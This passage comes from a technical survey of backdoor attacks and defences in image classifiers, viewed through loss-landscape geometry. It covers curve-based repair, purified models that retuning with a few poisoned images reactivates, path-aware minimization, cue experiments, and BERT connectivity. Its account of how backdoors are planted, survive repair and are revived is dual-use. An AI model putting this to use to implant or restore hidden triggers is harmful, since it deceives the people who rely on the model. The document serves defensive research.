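| Random noise on $W_0$ | 21 / 97 | 21 / 97 | 13 / 51 | 13 / 51 |

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning removed the backdoor about as well as the curve did, though it lowered clean accuracy by a few more points. Removing the backdoor there did not require a second network. On SVHN, the curve did much better than fine-tuning, especially with 250 images, so joining two networks can improve on clean training alone.

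Part of that advantage may come from how far each method moves the weights. Zhao and colleagues found fine-tuning very sensitive to its learning rate. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a rate of 0.01 gave higher clean accuracy than the curve but left ASR at about 40%. A rate of 0.05 lowered ASR faster but could reduce clean accuracy more.

### How far the weights move

To check that the repair was not due to luck, Zhao and colleagues made 1,000 noisy copies of a backdoored network. The copies had poor clean accuracy and a high attack success rate, so the researchers concluded that a random change is very unlikely to produce a good repaired network.

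The comparison isn't even, though. For each weight, the standard deviation of the noise equalled the absolute difference between the two end networks. A typical noisy copy is therefore about as far from $W_0$ as $W_1$ is. The repaired network at $t=0.1$ differs from $W_0$ by

$$\varphi(0.1) - W_0 = 0.1\,(W_1 - W_0) + 0.18\,\delta,$$

which is about a tenth of that distance if the bend is small. Zhao and colleagues did not list the actual distances or try random steps of equal length. The high ASR of the noisy copies is also hard to interpret. A broken network that gives every picture the target label has an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of about 10%, whether or not it still detects the trigger.

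The backdoor disappears surprisingly early, when 81% of each weight still comes from the backdoored network. In the two-weight model, the attack still works after the trigger weight is cut to 81% of its value, from 1.6 to 1.3. But if a signal passes through VGG's 16 layers along connections that each keep 81% of their strength, and nothing else supplies it, only about $0.81^{16}$, or 3%, of it is left at the end. Clean signals would shrink too, but clean training adjusts $\theta$ to restore them, and it does not push $\theta$ to restore the trigger signal. This rough calculation ignores biases and normalisation, but it suggests how a small step could remove a backdoor without harming clean accuracy.

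When Zhao and colleagues poisoned 30% of one endpoint network's training data and 10% of the other's, ASR again fell quickly along the curve. It also fell on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. However, all these backdoors used fixed patches, and the two networks in each pair had learned the same kind of trigger.

### The re-test with a fine-tuned copy

Someone with only one backdoored network can fine-tune a copy and use it as the other end of the curve. Zhao and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning the copy for 100 passes over 2,000 clean images. The trigger no longer worked on the copy, so ASR had to fall somewhere along the curve. On a curve trained on 250 images, the attack failed completely by $t=0.25$, but clean accuracy there was lower than the fine-tuned copy's.

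Peng and colleagues used a slightly fine-tuned copy and tested many more triggers. They trained each curve for 200 passes over 5% of the clean training set (2,500 pictures for CIFAR-10) and took the network at $t=0.4$. The table shows ASR before and after the repair, in per cent. The poisoning rate was 5% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. The LF attack designs its trigger by analysing the picture's spatial frequencies.

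| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | ImageNet100, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 88.74 → 7.62 | 93.92 → 55.21 | 99.86 → 99.86 |
| Blended | 99.61 → 99.01 | 99.43 → 96.56 | 98.04 → 97.58 |
| SSBA | 94.91 → 92.06 | 90.39 → 81.84 | 99.43 → 97.72 |
| WaNet | 85.50 → 20.83 | 94.32 → 2.45 | 90.69 → 25.52 |
| LF | 98.03 → 97.32 | 96.29 → 1.02 | 99.56 → 99.03 |
| SIG | 95.06 → 95.82 | 97.23 → 99.87 | 70.08 → 77.84 |
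| Input-aware | 90.20 → 95.49 | 93.34 → 5.44 | 65.13 → 68.55 |

Clean accuracy stayed high. For the ResNet-18 attacked with Blended, for example, it was 93.66% before the repair and 93.23% after. The backdoor remained even though the curve had low clean loss.

Which backdoor survived depended on the network. The LF backdoor survived in ResNet-18 and vanished in VGG-19, while the BadNets backdoor nearly vanished in ResNet-18 and survived in about half the cases in VGG-19. Results were also uneven for image encoders, which turn pictures into features for other tasks. For encoders trained without labels on CIFAR-10, the repair cut ASR from 99.65% to 7.92% on one task but only from 98.71% to 65.58% on another. For CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, ASR stayed above 96% on every task.

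### Why the choice of ends could matter

Peng and colleagues attribute the failure to the curve's endpoints being too close together. In their SSBA example, the backdoored network and its fine-tuned copy lie in the same basin, and backdoor loss stays low along the curve between them.

The training procedure helps explain why. Training starts from the straight line between a network and its slightly altered copy, which already has low clean loss, so the gradients are small and $\theta$ hardly moves. All three sets of weights in the mixture also produce the trigger response with the same neurons, so mixing them doesn't weaken it. The two-weight model behaves the same way.

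Garipov and colleagues found that error halfway along the straight line between two separately trained networks can be as high as random guessing. Clean training then has to rebuild a working network in the middle using only clean pictures. On this account, the repair works because there is a barrier in clean loss on the starting line. Peng and colleagues' method fits this account. It reorders the neurons in a copy of a backdoored network so that the copy computes the same function as the original, but networks along the straight line between them perform poorly. This method cut the ASR of Blended to 10.53%.

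Some evidence in the re-test suggests that repair works better when the network still has much to learn from clean data, even when the endpoints of the curve are close. SIG puts its stripes only on pictures of the target class, which makes up 10% of CIFAR-10. At a 10% poisoning rate, every training picture of that class must therefore have carried the stripes. The resulting ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of only 84.48%. Repair raised this to 90.06% and cut ASR from 97.43% to 1.33%. At a 5% rate, the training data also included pictures of the target class without stripes, and clean accuracy started at 93.29%. Repair barely changed that accuracy, and ASR stayed at about 95%. In the first case, clean pictures of the target class contradict what the network has learned about the stripes, so clean gradients can change its response to the trigger.

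The pattern is similar on VGG-19, where repair removed exactly the three attacks whose networks started with a clean accuracy below 90%: WaNet, LF and Input-aware. But room for improvement on clean data evidently isn't always enough for repair to remove an attack. On ImageNet100, repair raised the Input-aware network's clean accuracy from 77.66% to 83.54% without lowering its ASR.

The two studies also differ in other ways, so the ends of the curves may not be the only cause of the different results. Zhao and colleagues trained their curves on test pictures that had not been used to train the networks, while Peng and colleagues used training pictures, which a network usually fits already and which therefore produce smaller gradients. The architectures and values of $t$ differed as well. In the most closely matched experiments, which used a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning and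 2,500 clean pictures, ASR fell to similar levels despite the different ends, 1.1% in one study and 2.01% in the other.

The results differ in other settings. The BadNets backdoor survived the re-test in VGG-19 at a 5% poisoning rate and in ResNet-50 on ImageNet100, and so did backdoors with triggers that Zhao and colleagues did not test, such as Blended. Isolating the effect of the endpoints would require comparing two curves, with the same clean images and the same $t$. One curve would join two separately trained networks backdoored with, say, the Blended trigger, and the other would join one of those networks to its fine-tuned copy. The comparison would also need to include the fine-tuned copy's own ASR, which Peng and colleagues' tables omit, because if the copy is still backdoored, both ends of its curve are backdoored and the attack need not fail between them.

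### The same ends, joined by two different curves

If a clean-trained curve between two backdoored networks has a low attack success rate (ASR), there may be no backdoored networks with low clean loss in the region between them. Alternatively, the region may contain many such networks, and clean training may bend the curve away from them.

A control experiment could separate these possibilities. It would train two curves between the same two fixed backdoored networks, from the same starting point. One curve would be trained on clean pictures and the other on the same pictures plus triggered ones with the attacker's label. The experiment would then measure clean loss, backdoor loss and ASR along both curves and along the untrained straight line between the networks.

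If the curve trained with triggers keeps the backdoor and the clean-trained curve loses it, the fall in ASR comes from the training data. If the curve trained with triggers also loses it, the region is the more likely explanation, although the search may have failed. If ASR is low on the straight line while clean accuracy is high, averaging the weights removes the backdoor without any training.

Zhao and colleagues came close to this control in a test of an attacker who anticipates the repair. They trained two backdoored VGG networks separately, then trained a curve between them on the poisoned data, updating the end networks as well. Everywhere along this curve, the attack failed on less than 5% of triggered test pictures. They then trained a new curve between the updated end networks on clean pictures. The new curve was free of the backdoor from about $t=0.25$ to $t=0.75$. With 2,500 clean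 pictures, the network at $t=0.27$ had a clean accuracy of 90% and an ASR below 4%.

The backdoor thus works throughout one curve joining the two networks and mostly fails on another. For this pair, the low ASR and the barrier in backdoor loss are features of the clean-trained curve, not of the whole region between the networks.

This falls short of the full control because the ends moved while the backdoored curve was forming. It shows that a continuous family of backdoored networks can connect two distant-looking solutions, but not that one connects any two backdoored networks as training first produced them. The preparation also changed the region around the ends. On the clean-trained curve, the backdoor now persisted to about $t=0.25$ instead of disappearing by $t=0.1$.

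Peng and colleagues saw a similar contrast with a BadNets network trained together with a backdoored curve. Backdoor loss was low on that curve but much higher on a curve trained on clean images. They attribute the difference partly to the clean training data. However, their repair may have used a different second endpoint, so the two curves may not connect the same pair of networks.

### Theorems on connected low-loss sets

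According to Tatro, Chen and colleagues, experiments have shown that a learned curve can join two minima with nearly constant loss. Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, proved that such paths exist under a condition called dropout stability. Roughly, a network is dropout stable if at least half the neurons in each hidden layer can be removed, and the rest rescaled, without raising its loss by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. Any two dropout-stable ReLU networks of the same design are joined by a path whose loss never exceeds the larger of their two losses by more than $\varepsilon$.

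The idea is easiest to see with one hidden layer, where the network computes

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\,\sigma(b_i \cdot x).$$

Here $b_i$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $i$, $a_i$ its outgoing weights, and $\sigma$ is the ReLU function. The output is linear in the outgoing weights, and cross-entropy is convex in the output. If only the outgoing weights move, and in a straight line, the loss can't rise above the larger of its two end values. The path from network $A$ to network $B$ goes as follows:

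1. Reduce the outgoing weights of half of $A$'s neurons to zero and rescale the others. By assumption, loss rises by at most $\varepsilon$.
2. Change the incoming weights of the idle neurons until they match the half that $B$ needs. The output doesn't change, because these neurons have no outgoing weight.
3. Move the outgoing weights from $A$'s half to $B$'s half. The output changes evenly from that of the reduced $A$ to that of the reduced $B$.
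4. Use the newly idle neurons to put everything in $B$'s order, then restore the rest of $B$.

The argument works for any set of labelled examples, so we can apply it to clean and triggered pictures separately or together. Let $A$ be backdoored and $B$ clean, and suppose both are dropout stable on clean data. Then they lie in one connected region of low clean loss. Step 3 averages their scores on a triggered picture, with increasing weight on $B$, until the true label scores higher than the attacker's. Backdoor loss must rise from $A$ to $B$, but it has no barrier during that step because the loss is convex in the scores.

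Suppose both networks carry the same backdoor, and each can lose half its neurons without greatly increasing the combined loss on clean and triggered pictures. The theorem then gives a path between them along which the combined loss stays low. In step 3, any triggered picture that both reduced networks assign to the target label keeps that label, because a label that scores highest in both also scores highest in every average of their scores. Separately trained backdoored networks would therefore be connected through other backdoored networks, even where the attack stops working along a curve trained between them on clean data.

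These conclusions depend on dropout stability holding for the relevant loss. A network that is stable on clean data may not be stable on triggered data, because the half of the network that is enough for clean pictures may leave out neurons that the backdoor needs.

Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, instead assume that the smallest network able to reach zero loss does so only at isolated points that differ only in the order of the neurons. Adding one neuron to each layer then connects all these points into a single set of zero-loss solutions.

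That assumption doesn't suit clean data that don't determine how a network responds to the trigger. A clean and a backdoored network could then both reach zero clean loss while computing different functions, so they couldn't be reorderings of each other. The assumption is more plausible when the data also determine the response to triggered pictures, but the theorem then concerns connections among backdoored solutions. Neither theorem bounds the length of the connecting path or guarantees that a Bezier curve with one trainable point can follow it.

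## Straight lines between backdoored, purified and clean networks

The two endpoints of a straight line in weight space determine every network on it, whereas a curve between the same endpoints can be trained to keep or lose a backdoor. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) drew straight lines from backdoored networks to purified models, which are copies of the same networks after a repair method has lowered their ASR. The attack stops working somewhere on each line, and the position of that point varied considerably with the repair method.

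### From a backdoored network to its repaired copies

Min and colleagues planted four backdoors: BadNets, Blended, SSBA and a label-consistent attack, which leaves every training label correct, as SIG does. Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10 and a 5% poisoning rate. They repaired each network with several published methods:

- ANP prunes neurons that it identifies as carrying the backdoor.
- I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST are three forms of fine-tuning on clean pictures.
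- BTI-DBF reconstructs an approximate trigger from the network, adds it to pictures and trains on them under their true labels.

For comparison, they added exact purification, in which the defender knows the real trigger, adds it to 10% of the tuning pictures and keeps their true labels. A real defender rarely knows the trigger, so exact purification serves as a reference for a thorough repair.

On each line, $t=0$ is the backdoored network and $t=1$ is the purified model. The height is the backdoor error, $1-\text{ASR}$, so it is near zero where the attack works. Moving from the ordinary purified models back toward the backdoored network, ASR averaged over the attacks climbed above 20% at $t$ below 0.5. On the line to the exactly purified model, ASR stayed at or below 2% until $t$ fell under 0.2, where more than 80% of each weight comes from the backdoored network. Min and colleagues concluded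 that ordinary purification stops too soon, at weights where the attack fails but that are still close to the backdoored network's.

For example, the backdoored version of the two-weight model has a trigger weight $v$ of 1.6, and the attack fails once $v$ drops below 1. Suppose three repairs all leave $w$ at 1 but lower $v$ by different amounts.

| Trigger weight after repair | Score on triggered $x=-1$ | Attack fails beyond $t$ = | Rise in $v$ that restores the attack |
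|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.86 | 0.1 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.38 | 1.0 |
| −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.29 | 1.5 |

All three repaired models have an ASR of zero, but they can be distinguished by testing models along the straight line from the backdoored model to each one. When the repair was small, the attack survives along most of that line. Based on the last column, a second test would be to measure how much retraining brings the attack back.

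The real curves are harder to interpret because $t$ measures a fraction of the line, not a distance. In the two-weight model, the attack always fails at a distance of 0.6 from the backdoored weights, so the $t$ at which it fails depends only on the length of the line. If the attack on a real network fails at a small $t$, the purified model may be far away, or the trigger response may collapse unusually fast in that direction. Min and colleagues plotted backdoor error against $t$ alone, so we can't distinguish these two cases from their curves.

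### Bringing the backdoor back with a few pictures

In the second test, a retuning attack, Min and colleagues fine-tuned each purified model for five passes over 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Only 5 of these were poisoned for BadNets, 1 for Blended, 10 for SSBA and 2 for the label-consistent attack. The numbers had to be this small because 10 BadNets pictures would have considerably raised even a clean network's ASR, and the test would then have measured ordinary learning of the backdoor from the new pictures.

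The table gives ASR before and after retuning, in per cent, for ResNet-18 at a 5% poisoning rate.

| Network | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.57 → 0.20 | 0.90 → 8.12 | 0.61 → 1.26 | 0.81 → 1.33 |
| Exact purification | 0.94 → 1.08 | 3.37 → 4.93 | 0.53 → 2.47 | 0.52 → 0.41 |
| ANP | 4.24 → 100 | 0.30 → 54.93 | 0.44 → 82.74 | 0.92 → 97.92 |
| I-BAU | 1.61 → 100 | 5.77 → 100 | 1.63 → 93.99 | 2.49 → 99.29 |
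| FT-SAM | 2.14 → 100 | 2.01 → 78.93 | 4.80 → 72.20 | 3.14 → 97.91 |
| FST | 0.78 → 100 | 0.81 → 99.87 | 0.63 → 85.53 | 0.41 → 90.36 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.08 → 100 | 0.00 → 99.80 | 2.46 → 68.57 | 2.64 → 99.97 |

Five images fully restored the BadNets backdoor in every ordinarily purified model but had no effect on a clean network. On average across the experiments, ASR rose back to about 82% in ANP models and about 85% in FST models, though both methods had been among the best by the usual measure.

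A few purified models resisted retuning better. For a ResNet-50 attacked with BadNets and purified with I-BAU, retuning raised the ASR only from 1.23% to 17.94%. At a 1% poisoning rate, the ASR of a model attacked with Blended and purified with ANP rose from 0.29% to 0.82%, less than the clean network's rise to 2.77%. Retuning usually restores the backdoor, but how easily depends on the network, the attack and the purification method.

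Retuning measures how quickly a network relearns the backdoor, which is related to distance but not the same. A purified model might relearn fast because it is close to weights where the attack works, or because the backdoor loss is steep at its current weights. Exact purification may have done well because the network lost its response to the trigger, or because training on the same trigger with true labels gave it a negative response, like the model with $v=-0.5$ in the table above. On Blended, the purified network resisted retuning better than a network never trained on the trigger, which fits the second explanation, although the difference of three percentage points is small.

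An attacker usually can't retrain the defender's model, so Min and colleagues also tried to reactivate the backdoor without changing any weights. They trained a small network to add a faint pattern to each picture, changing each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. The network learned to make the purified model's outputs on the altered picture match the retuned model's outputs on the original. Adding this pattern to pictures with the trigger raised the ASR of purified models by 66 percentage points on average. The pattern rarely produced the target label on pictures without the trigger.

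Part of the contrast between purified and clean networks comes from how the researchers trained the pattern. Their first version also fooled clean networks, as an adversarial example would. They then added a penalty for fooling the exactly purified model, which stood in for a clean one, and the pattern no longer worked on clean networks. The contrast is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that the trigger response survives in the purified weights but is too weak to determine the prediction.

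### Path-aware minimization

If purified models relearn the backdoor because they are too close to the backdoored network, then pushing them further along the same line should protect them. Min and colleagues built a repair method to do this and called it path-aware minimization. Let $W_0$ be the backdoored weights and $W$ the current ones, which start at $W_0$. Each training step goes as follows:

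1. Draw a batch of clean pictures and pictures carrying the approximate trigger from BTI-DBF, all with their true labels.
2. Compute the direction back to the backdoored network, $W_d = W_0 - W$.
3. Take a step of fixed length $\rho$ in that direction, to $\tilde W = W + \rho\, W_d/\|W_d\|$.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss at $\tilde W$, where the trigger response should be stronger than at $W$.
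5. Apply that gradient to $W$ itself: $W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\nabla L(\tilde W)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

(At the very first step $W_d$ is zero and has no direction, so an implementation has to treat that step separately.)

The method thus looks for weights $W$ such that the network a distance $\rho$ closer to $W_0$ already handles triggered pictures correctly. In the two-weight model, training on triggered pictures with true labels minimises $\tfrac12 v^2$ once $w$ is 1, and stops at $v=0$. Path-aware minimization replaces $v$ by $v+\rho$ and stops at $v=-\rho$, which is the third row of the earlier table when $\rho=0.5$. The repair goes past the clean model by a margin of $\rho$, so a retuning attack has to move the weights further.

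Real networks behaved much as this predicts. For ResNet-18 at 5% poisoning, the average ASR over the four attacks was 2.24% after the repair and 4.55% after retuning. With exact purification, which uses the real trigger, it rose from 1.34% to 2.22%. Clean accuracy after path-aware minimization was 92.68%, down from 94.57% in the backdoored networks. Backdoor error now stayed high along most of each straight line, as it does for exact purification. Results were weaker in some other settings. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, for example, the average ASR rose from 1.56% to 7.48%, and SSBA alone reached 14.26%.

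The most persuasive numbers come from varying the step length. The table shows ResNet-18 models attacked with Blended.

| Step length $\rho$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy after repair, % | 94.03 | 93.64 | 93.34 | 92.12 | 91.99 |
| ASR after repair, % | 6.33 | 2.07 | 1.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| ASR after retuning, % | 33.29 | 10.06 | 2.69 | 2.62 | 0.30 |

Between $\rho=0.3$ and $\rho=0.5$, ASR after repair hardly changes, but ASR after retuning falls from 10% to under 3%. The longer step adds a margin of safety against retuning that ordinary testing can't detect. It also lowers clean accuracy, which the two-weight model doesn't predict because $v$ has no effect on clean pictures in that model. In a real network, moving away from the backdoored weights evidently disturbs something that clean accuracy also depends on.

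To test whether the direction of the weight shift matters, Min and colleagues combined the same approximate triggers with sharpness-aware minimization, the method behind FT-SAM. This method also computes its gradient at shifted weights, but shifts them towards higher loss instead of towards $W_0$. Before retuning, the control was already weak on Blended, with an ASR of 42%, but ASR was below 8% for the other three attacks. After retuning, ASR rose to between 92% and 100% for all four.

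So the intervention supports the distance explanation, but path-aware minimization may instead work by unlearning the trigger more thoroughly, because the network makes more mistakes on triggered pictures near $W_0$ and the gradients there are larger. This design can't separate the effect of distance from that of more thorough unlearning. Wei and colleagues' method, which moves the weights further along the line through a fine-tuned model, suggests a way to do so. If networks moved outward in this way, with no trigger in the training data, also resisted retuning, distance would be the better explanation.

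### One basin or two

Min and colleagues concluded from these lines that backdoored and purified models lie in two separate basins. Every line from a backdoored network to a purified model showed what they call a significant error barrier. Lines from the exactly purified model to the other purified models had high backdoor error throughout, so they placed all the purified models in one basin.

The first part of this depends on what counts as a barrier. Backdoor error climbs from nearly zero at the backdoored end to nearly 100% at the purified end, so there is almost no room for a hump between them. But our definition measures the rise above a linear interpolation between the two end values, so an early climb counts as a barrier. At $t=0.2$ on the line to the exactly purified model, backdoor error was about 98%, compared with an interpolated value of about 20%, which gives a barrier of 78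 points.

The barrier in backdoor error may not be a barrier in backdoor loss. Backdoor error changes only when the target label stops being the top prediction, so it can jump where the loss rises smoothly. In the two-weight model, the line from $v=1.6$ to $v=0$ has no barrier in backdoor loss, yet backdoor error jumps from 0 to 100% at $t=0.375$, 62 points above the straight line joining the endpoint errors. A landscape with a single bowl can therefore produce the kind of curve that Min and colleagues took as a sign of two bowls. To tell whether the loss also has a barrier, we would need to measure backdoor loss along the same lines.

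The retuning results are also some evidence against a barrier around ordinary purified models. A handful of poisoned images and five short passes were enough to restore the attack, which is easier to explain if backdoor loss falls all the way from the purified weights to weights where the attack works. This isn't conclusive, because training in large steps can jump over a narrow barrier, and the retuned network may not end up where the backdoored one was.

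Another problem with calling the purified models one basin is that backdoor error is flat on the lines between them because the attack fails everywhere on those lines. The exactly purified model resists retuning and the BTI-DBF model doesn't, but both have a backdoor error near 100%, so the line between them is flat. This shows that no working backdoor lies on the line between the two models, but it is little evidence of how close either model is to one.

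An appendix to the same study reports clean error along the straight lines from the backdoored network to its purified copies, for ResNet-18 at 5% poisoning. There is almost no barrier for any of the purification methods, so the backdoored network and its purified copies share one basin in clean error. Neyshabur and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments would lead us to expect this, but the result is not evidence about clean networks trained separately.

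In Peng and colleagues' SSBA example, a backdoored network and its fine-tuned copy share a single basin. This need not conflict with Min and colleagues' result, because Peng and colleagues' copy still carried the backdoor, while the copies in Min and colleagues' experiment had lost it. Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned their copy only slightly, and backdoor loss was low at its end of the curve too.

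The two studies are compatible if we distinguish clean loss from backdoor loss. Fine-tuning and purification both leave a network in the same clean-loss basin as the backdoored network it came from. The attack works in only part of that basin, and a repair method can stop just outside that part. Neither study's results require a loss barrier between the part where the attack works and the part where it fails.

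### A box that gives away the label

Separate research has examined whether straight lines can connect networks that reach the same answers for different reasons. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) added a box of 3 by 3 pixels to CIFAR-10 pictures as a cue, with its position set by the picture's true class. Because the box is easier to recognise than an aeroplane or a cat, networks trained on such pictures come to depend on it. The researchers varied the share of training pictures with a box and trained other networks on pictures without any.

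They tested each network on four versions of the test set: with the right box, with no box, with the box in a random place, and with the right box on a picture from another class. A network ignores the box if moving it does not change the loss. Two networks count as mechanistically similar if they ignore the same attributes of the picture.

The team could find a low-loss quadratic curve, similar to the one Zhao and colleagues used, between a network that used the box and one that didn't. They found no low-loss straight line between the two, even after reordering neurons to match the networks as well as possible. A curve that kept the loss low on its training pictures did not keep it low on the altered test sets.

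Lubana and colleagues conjectured that if no ordering of the neurons makes two networks linearly connected, the networks must be mechanistically dissimilar. They proved a version of this for a simple network with one hidden layer,

$$f(x) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \sigma(w_i\cdot x),$$

where $w_i$ holds the weights of neuron $i$ and $\sigma$ is the ReLU function. The core of the argument is short. If every network on the line has zero loss, the output for each training example must be constant along it. Each neuron's output is a convex function of $t$, and convex functions can add up to a constant only if each one is a straight line. A ReLU gives a straight line only if it is on all the way or off all the way. The two end networks must therefore switch on the same neurons for the same examples. The researchers then argue that networks relying on attributes of different complexity, measured by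 how many linear pieces the decision boundary needs, can't match in this way under any ordering.

The conjecture runs in one direction only, so it doesn't imply that dissimilar networks are disconnected, and Lubana and colleagues note that linear models, such as the two-weight model, are an exception. Dissimilar deep networks can also be connected. The purified models differ from their backdoored parents by nearly 100 points of ASR, but there is almost no clean barrier between them. A backdoored network and its repaired copy can use the same neurons for clean pictures, so testing the line between them on clean pictures need not reveal the trigger.

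### Fine-tuning away a cue

Lubana and colleagues also tried to repair networks trained on pictures with boxes by fine-tuning them for 100 passes on pictures without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network stayed linearly connected to the original on pictures with boxes and still used the box. With a large rate, a barrier appeared between the two, and the fine-tuned network stopped using the box.

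A barrier also appeared, even at small learning rates, when every training picture had carried the right box. Such a network had learned nothing about the pictures themselves, so fine-tuning had to build new features. Both here and in the SIG result from Peng and colleagues' re-test of curve repair, training on clean pictures could correct something in the network. In the SIG case, every training picture of the target class had carried the stripes, and repair succeeded.

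The team then designed a repair method based on the barrier, called connectivity-based fine-tuning. It adds two terms to the ordinary loss on clean pictures. The barrier term pushes the loss on boxed pictures towards 1 at a random point on the line back to the original network. The invariance term pulls together the network's average internal features for boxed and unboxed pictures of each class. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 networks trained with a box on 70% of their pictures and then repaired using 2,500 clean ones.

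| Repair | No box | Right box | Box in random place | Right box, other picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, small rate | 74.9 | 98.8 | 16.3 | 91.1 |
| Fine-tuning, medium rate | 75.8 | 98.6 | 27.7 | 78.6 |
| Connectivity-based | 73.2 | 69.2 | 72.3 | 8.6 |
| Without the barrier term | 75.9 | 90.0 | 72.1 | 18.6 |
| Without the invariance term | 72.9 | 65.2 | 71.3 | 8.3 |

The last column is the closest measure here to an ASR, because it counts how often the prediction follows the box instead of the picture. Ordinary fine-tuning left this rate at 79% or more, while connectivity-based fine-tuning reduced it to chance. On CIFAR-10 the invariance term alone produced much of the reduction. On a CIFAR-100 version of the task the barrier term was essential, as the rate was 21.2% with both terms and 88.9% without the barrier term.

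The experiment can't quite isolate the barrier's effect on what the network relies on, because the barrier term also trains directly on boxed pictures and penalizes success on them. On a third data set, in which a picture of clothing served as the cue, removing the invariance term gave 74.6% accuracy without the cue and only 28.2% with it. That network had learned to go against the cue instead of ignoring it, which resembles the negative trigger weight that path-aware minimization produces in the two-weight model. Connectivity-based fine-tuning also needs pictures containing the cue, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger would first have to reconstruct it.

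### How far a cue resembles a trigger

The box is as small as a BadNets patch, and networks learn to use both because each is easier to detect than the picture's content. But Lubana and colleagues put the box on 60% to 90% of the training pictures in their repair experiments, while a backdoor attack usually poisons 10% or less. Their networks relied on the box for the ordinary task and did worse without it. A backdoored network has to learn the ordinary task without the trigger, since most of its training pictures don't contain one.

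The box also agrees with the true label, which matters more for the geometry. A network that ignores the box can still classify boxed pictures correctly, so both ends of a line can have low loss on those pictures, and a rise between them is a real barrier. A trigger contradicts the true label, so a network that ignores it always has high backdoor loss. The barriers between cue-using and cue-ignoring networks are therefore no precedent for the "barriers" between backdoored and purified models. Clean-label attacks such as SIG most resemble the cue experiments, at least in training, where SIG's striped trigger always agrees with the label.

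### Different strategies from the same starting weights

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied language models trained without a planted cue. The models were copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer. One task, MNLI, was to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. A network can score well on it with a crude rule, which is to answer yes if the two sentences share their words. To check for this rule, the researchers used sentence pairs that share words but where the second does not follow from the first, such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat".

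They interpolated between pairs of 100 fine-tuned networks and measured MNLI loss along each line. They measured distance by the convexity gap, the largest barrier on any stretch of the line, which catches humps that a comparison of the two ends can miss. The networks fell into two clusters, with large barriers between clusters but mostly none within them. The smaller cluster, of 12 networks, averaged 83.9% accuracy on MNLI, against 84.4% for the larger one, but 9.6% on the diagnostic set, against 30.1%. Barriers in the ordinary loss thus separated networks that used different strategies but performed almost identically on ordinary test data.

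The BERT result might suggest testing for backdoors by drawing lines between a suspect network and others and looking for barriers on clean data, but the results from purified models are evidence against such a test, because those lines were nearly flat on clean pictures. The two word strategies affect how a network handles every ordinary sentence pair, whereas a backdoor is designed to leave behavior on ordinary inputs unchanged. Min and colleagues also joined a network to a later version of itself, while the BERT networks were trained separately from the same starting weights. Even so, the BERT result shows that shared starting weights don't guarantee a flat line, at least for text.

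Juneja and colleagues also trained curves between the clusters. On the straight lines between clusters, MNLI loss had a peak and the diagnostic loss had none. On curves trained to keep MNLI loss nearly constant, the diagnostic loss had a peak instead. A path that looked safe on ordinary data therefore passed through networks that relied on word overlap, although one of its ends did so much less. Zhao and colleagues' curves between two backdoored networks, trained on clean data, also passed through networks that behaved differently from the ends, but there the unwanted behaviour was at the ends and not in between.

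The link between barriers and strategies did not hold for every task or model. On a grammar-judging task, one network out of 48 accounted for all the substantial gaps, and it generalised better than the rest. RoBERTa networks, which share BERT's architecture but were pretrained for longer, had barriers about as large as BERT's but formed no clear clusters. Two networks separated by a barrier on ordinary data may rely on different things, but the size of the barrier alone does not show whether they do.

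## Neuron reordering and what counts as one basin

Reordering the neurons in a layer changes a network's position in weight space but not the function it computes. Two networks can therefore compute exactly the same function, including any backdoor, and still be far apart. A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how this affects loss barriers.

### Swapping two neurons

Take the content $x$ and the trigger $s$ of the two-weight model as inputs. The network computes

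$$f(x,s) = 2\,\sigma(x) + 1.6\,\sigma(s) - 1,$$

where $\sigma$ is the ReLU function. It gives every picture the same score as the backdoored two-weight model. The first neuron has incoming weights $(1,0)$ and outgoing weight 2, so it responds only to the content. The second has incoming weights $(0,1)$ and outgoing weight 1.6, so it responds only to the trigger.

Swapping the two neurons, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged, because the output is a sum and the order of its terms doesn't matter. But all six weights change, so the swapped network is at a different point in weight space. The table shows points along the straight line from the original to the swapped copy.

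| Position $t$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on clean $x=+1$ | 1 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Score on clean $x=-1$ | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Score on triggered $x=-1$ | 0.6 | −0.15 | −1 | −0.15 | 0.6 |
| Backdoor loss | 0.08 | 0.66 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.08 |

Halfway between the two networks, both neurons have incoming weights $(0.5,0.5)$. On a triggered picture with $x=-1$, the content cancels the trigger, so neither neuron fires and the attack fails. Backdoor loss therefore has a barrier of 1.92 between the networks, even though they carry the same backdoor, while average clean loss rises by only 0.01.

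In a deep network, each hidden layer can have its own reordering. If the matrix $P_\ell$ reorders layer $\ell$, the weights and biases become

$$W_\ell' = P_\ell\, W_\ell\, P_{\ell-1}^{\top}, \qquad b_\ell' = P_\ell\, b_\ell,$$

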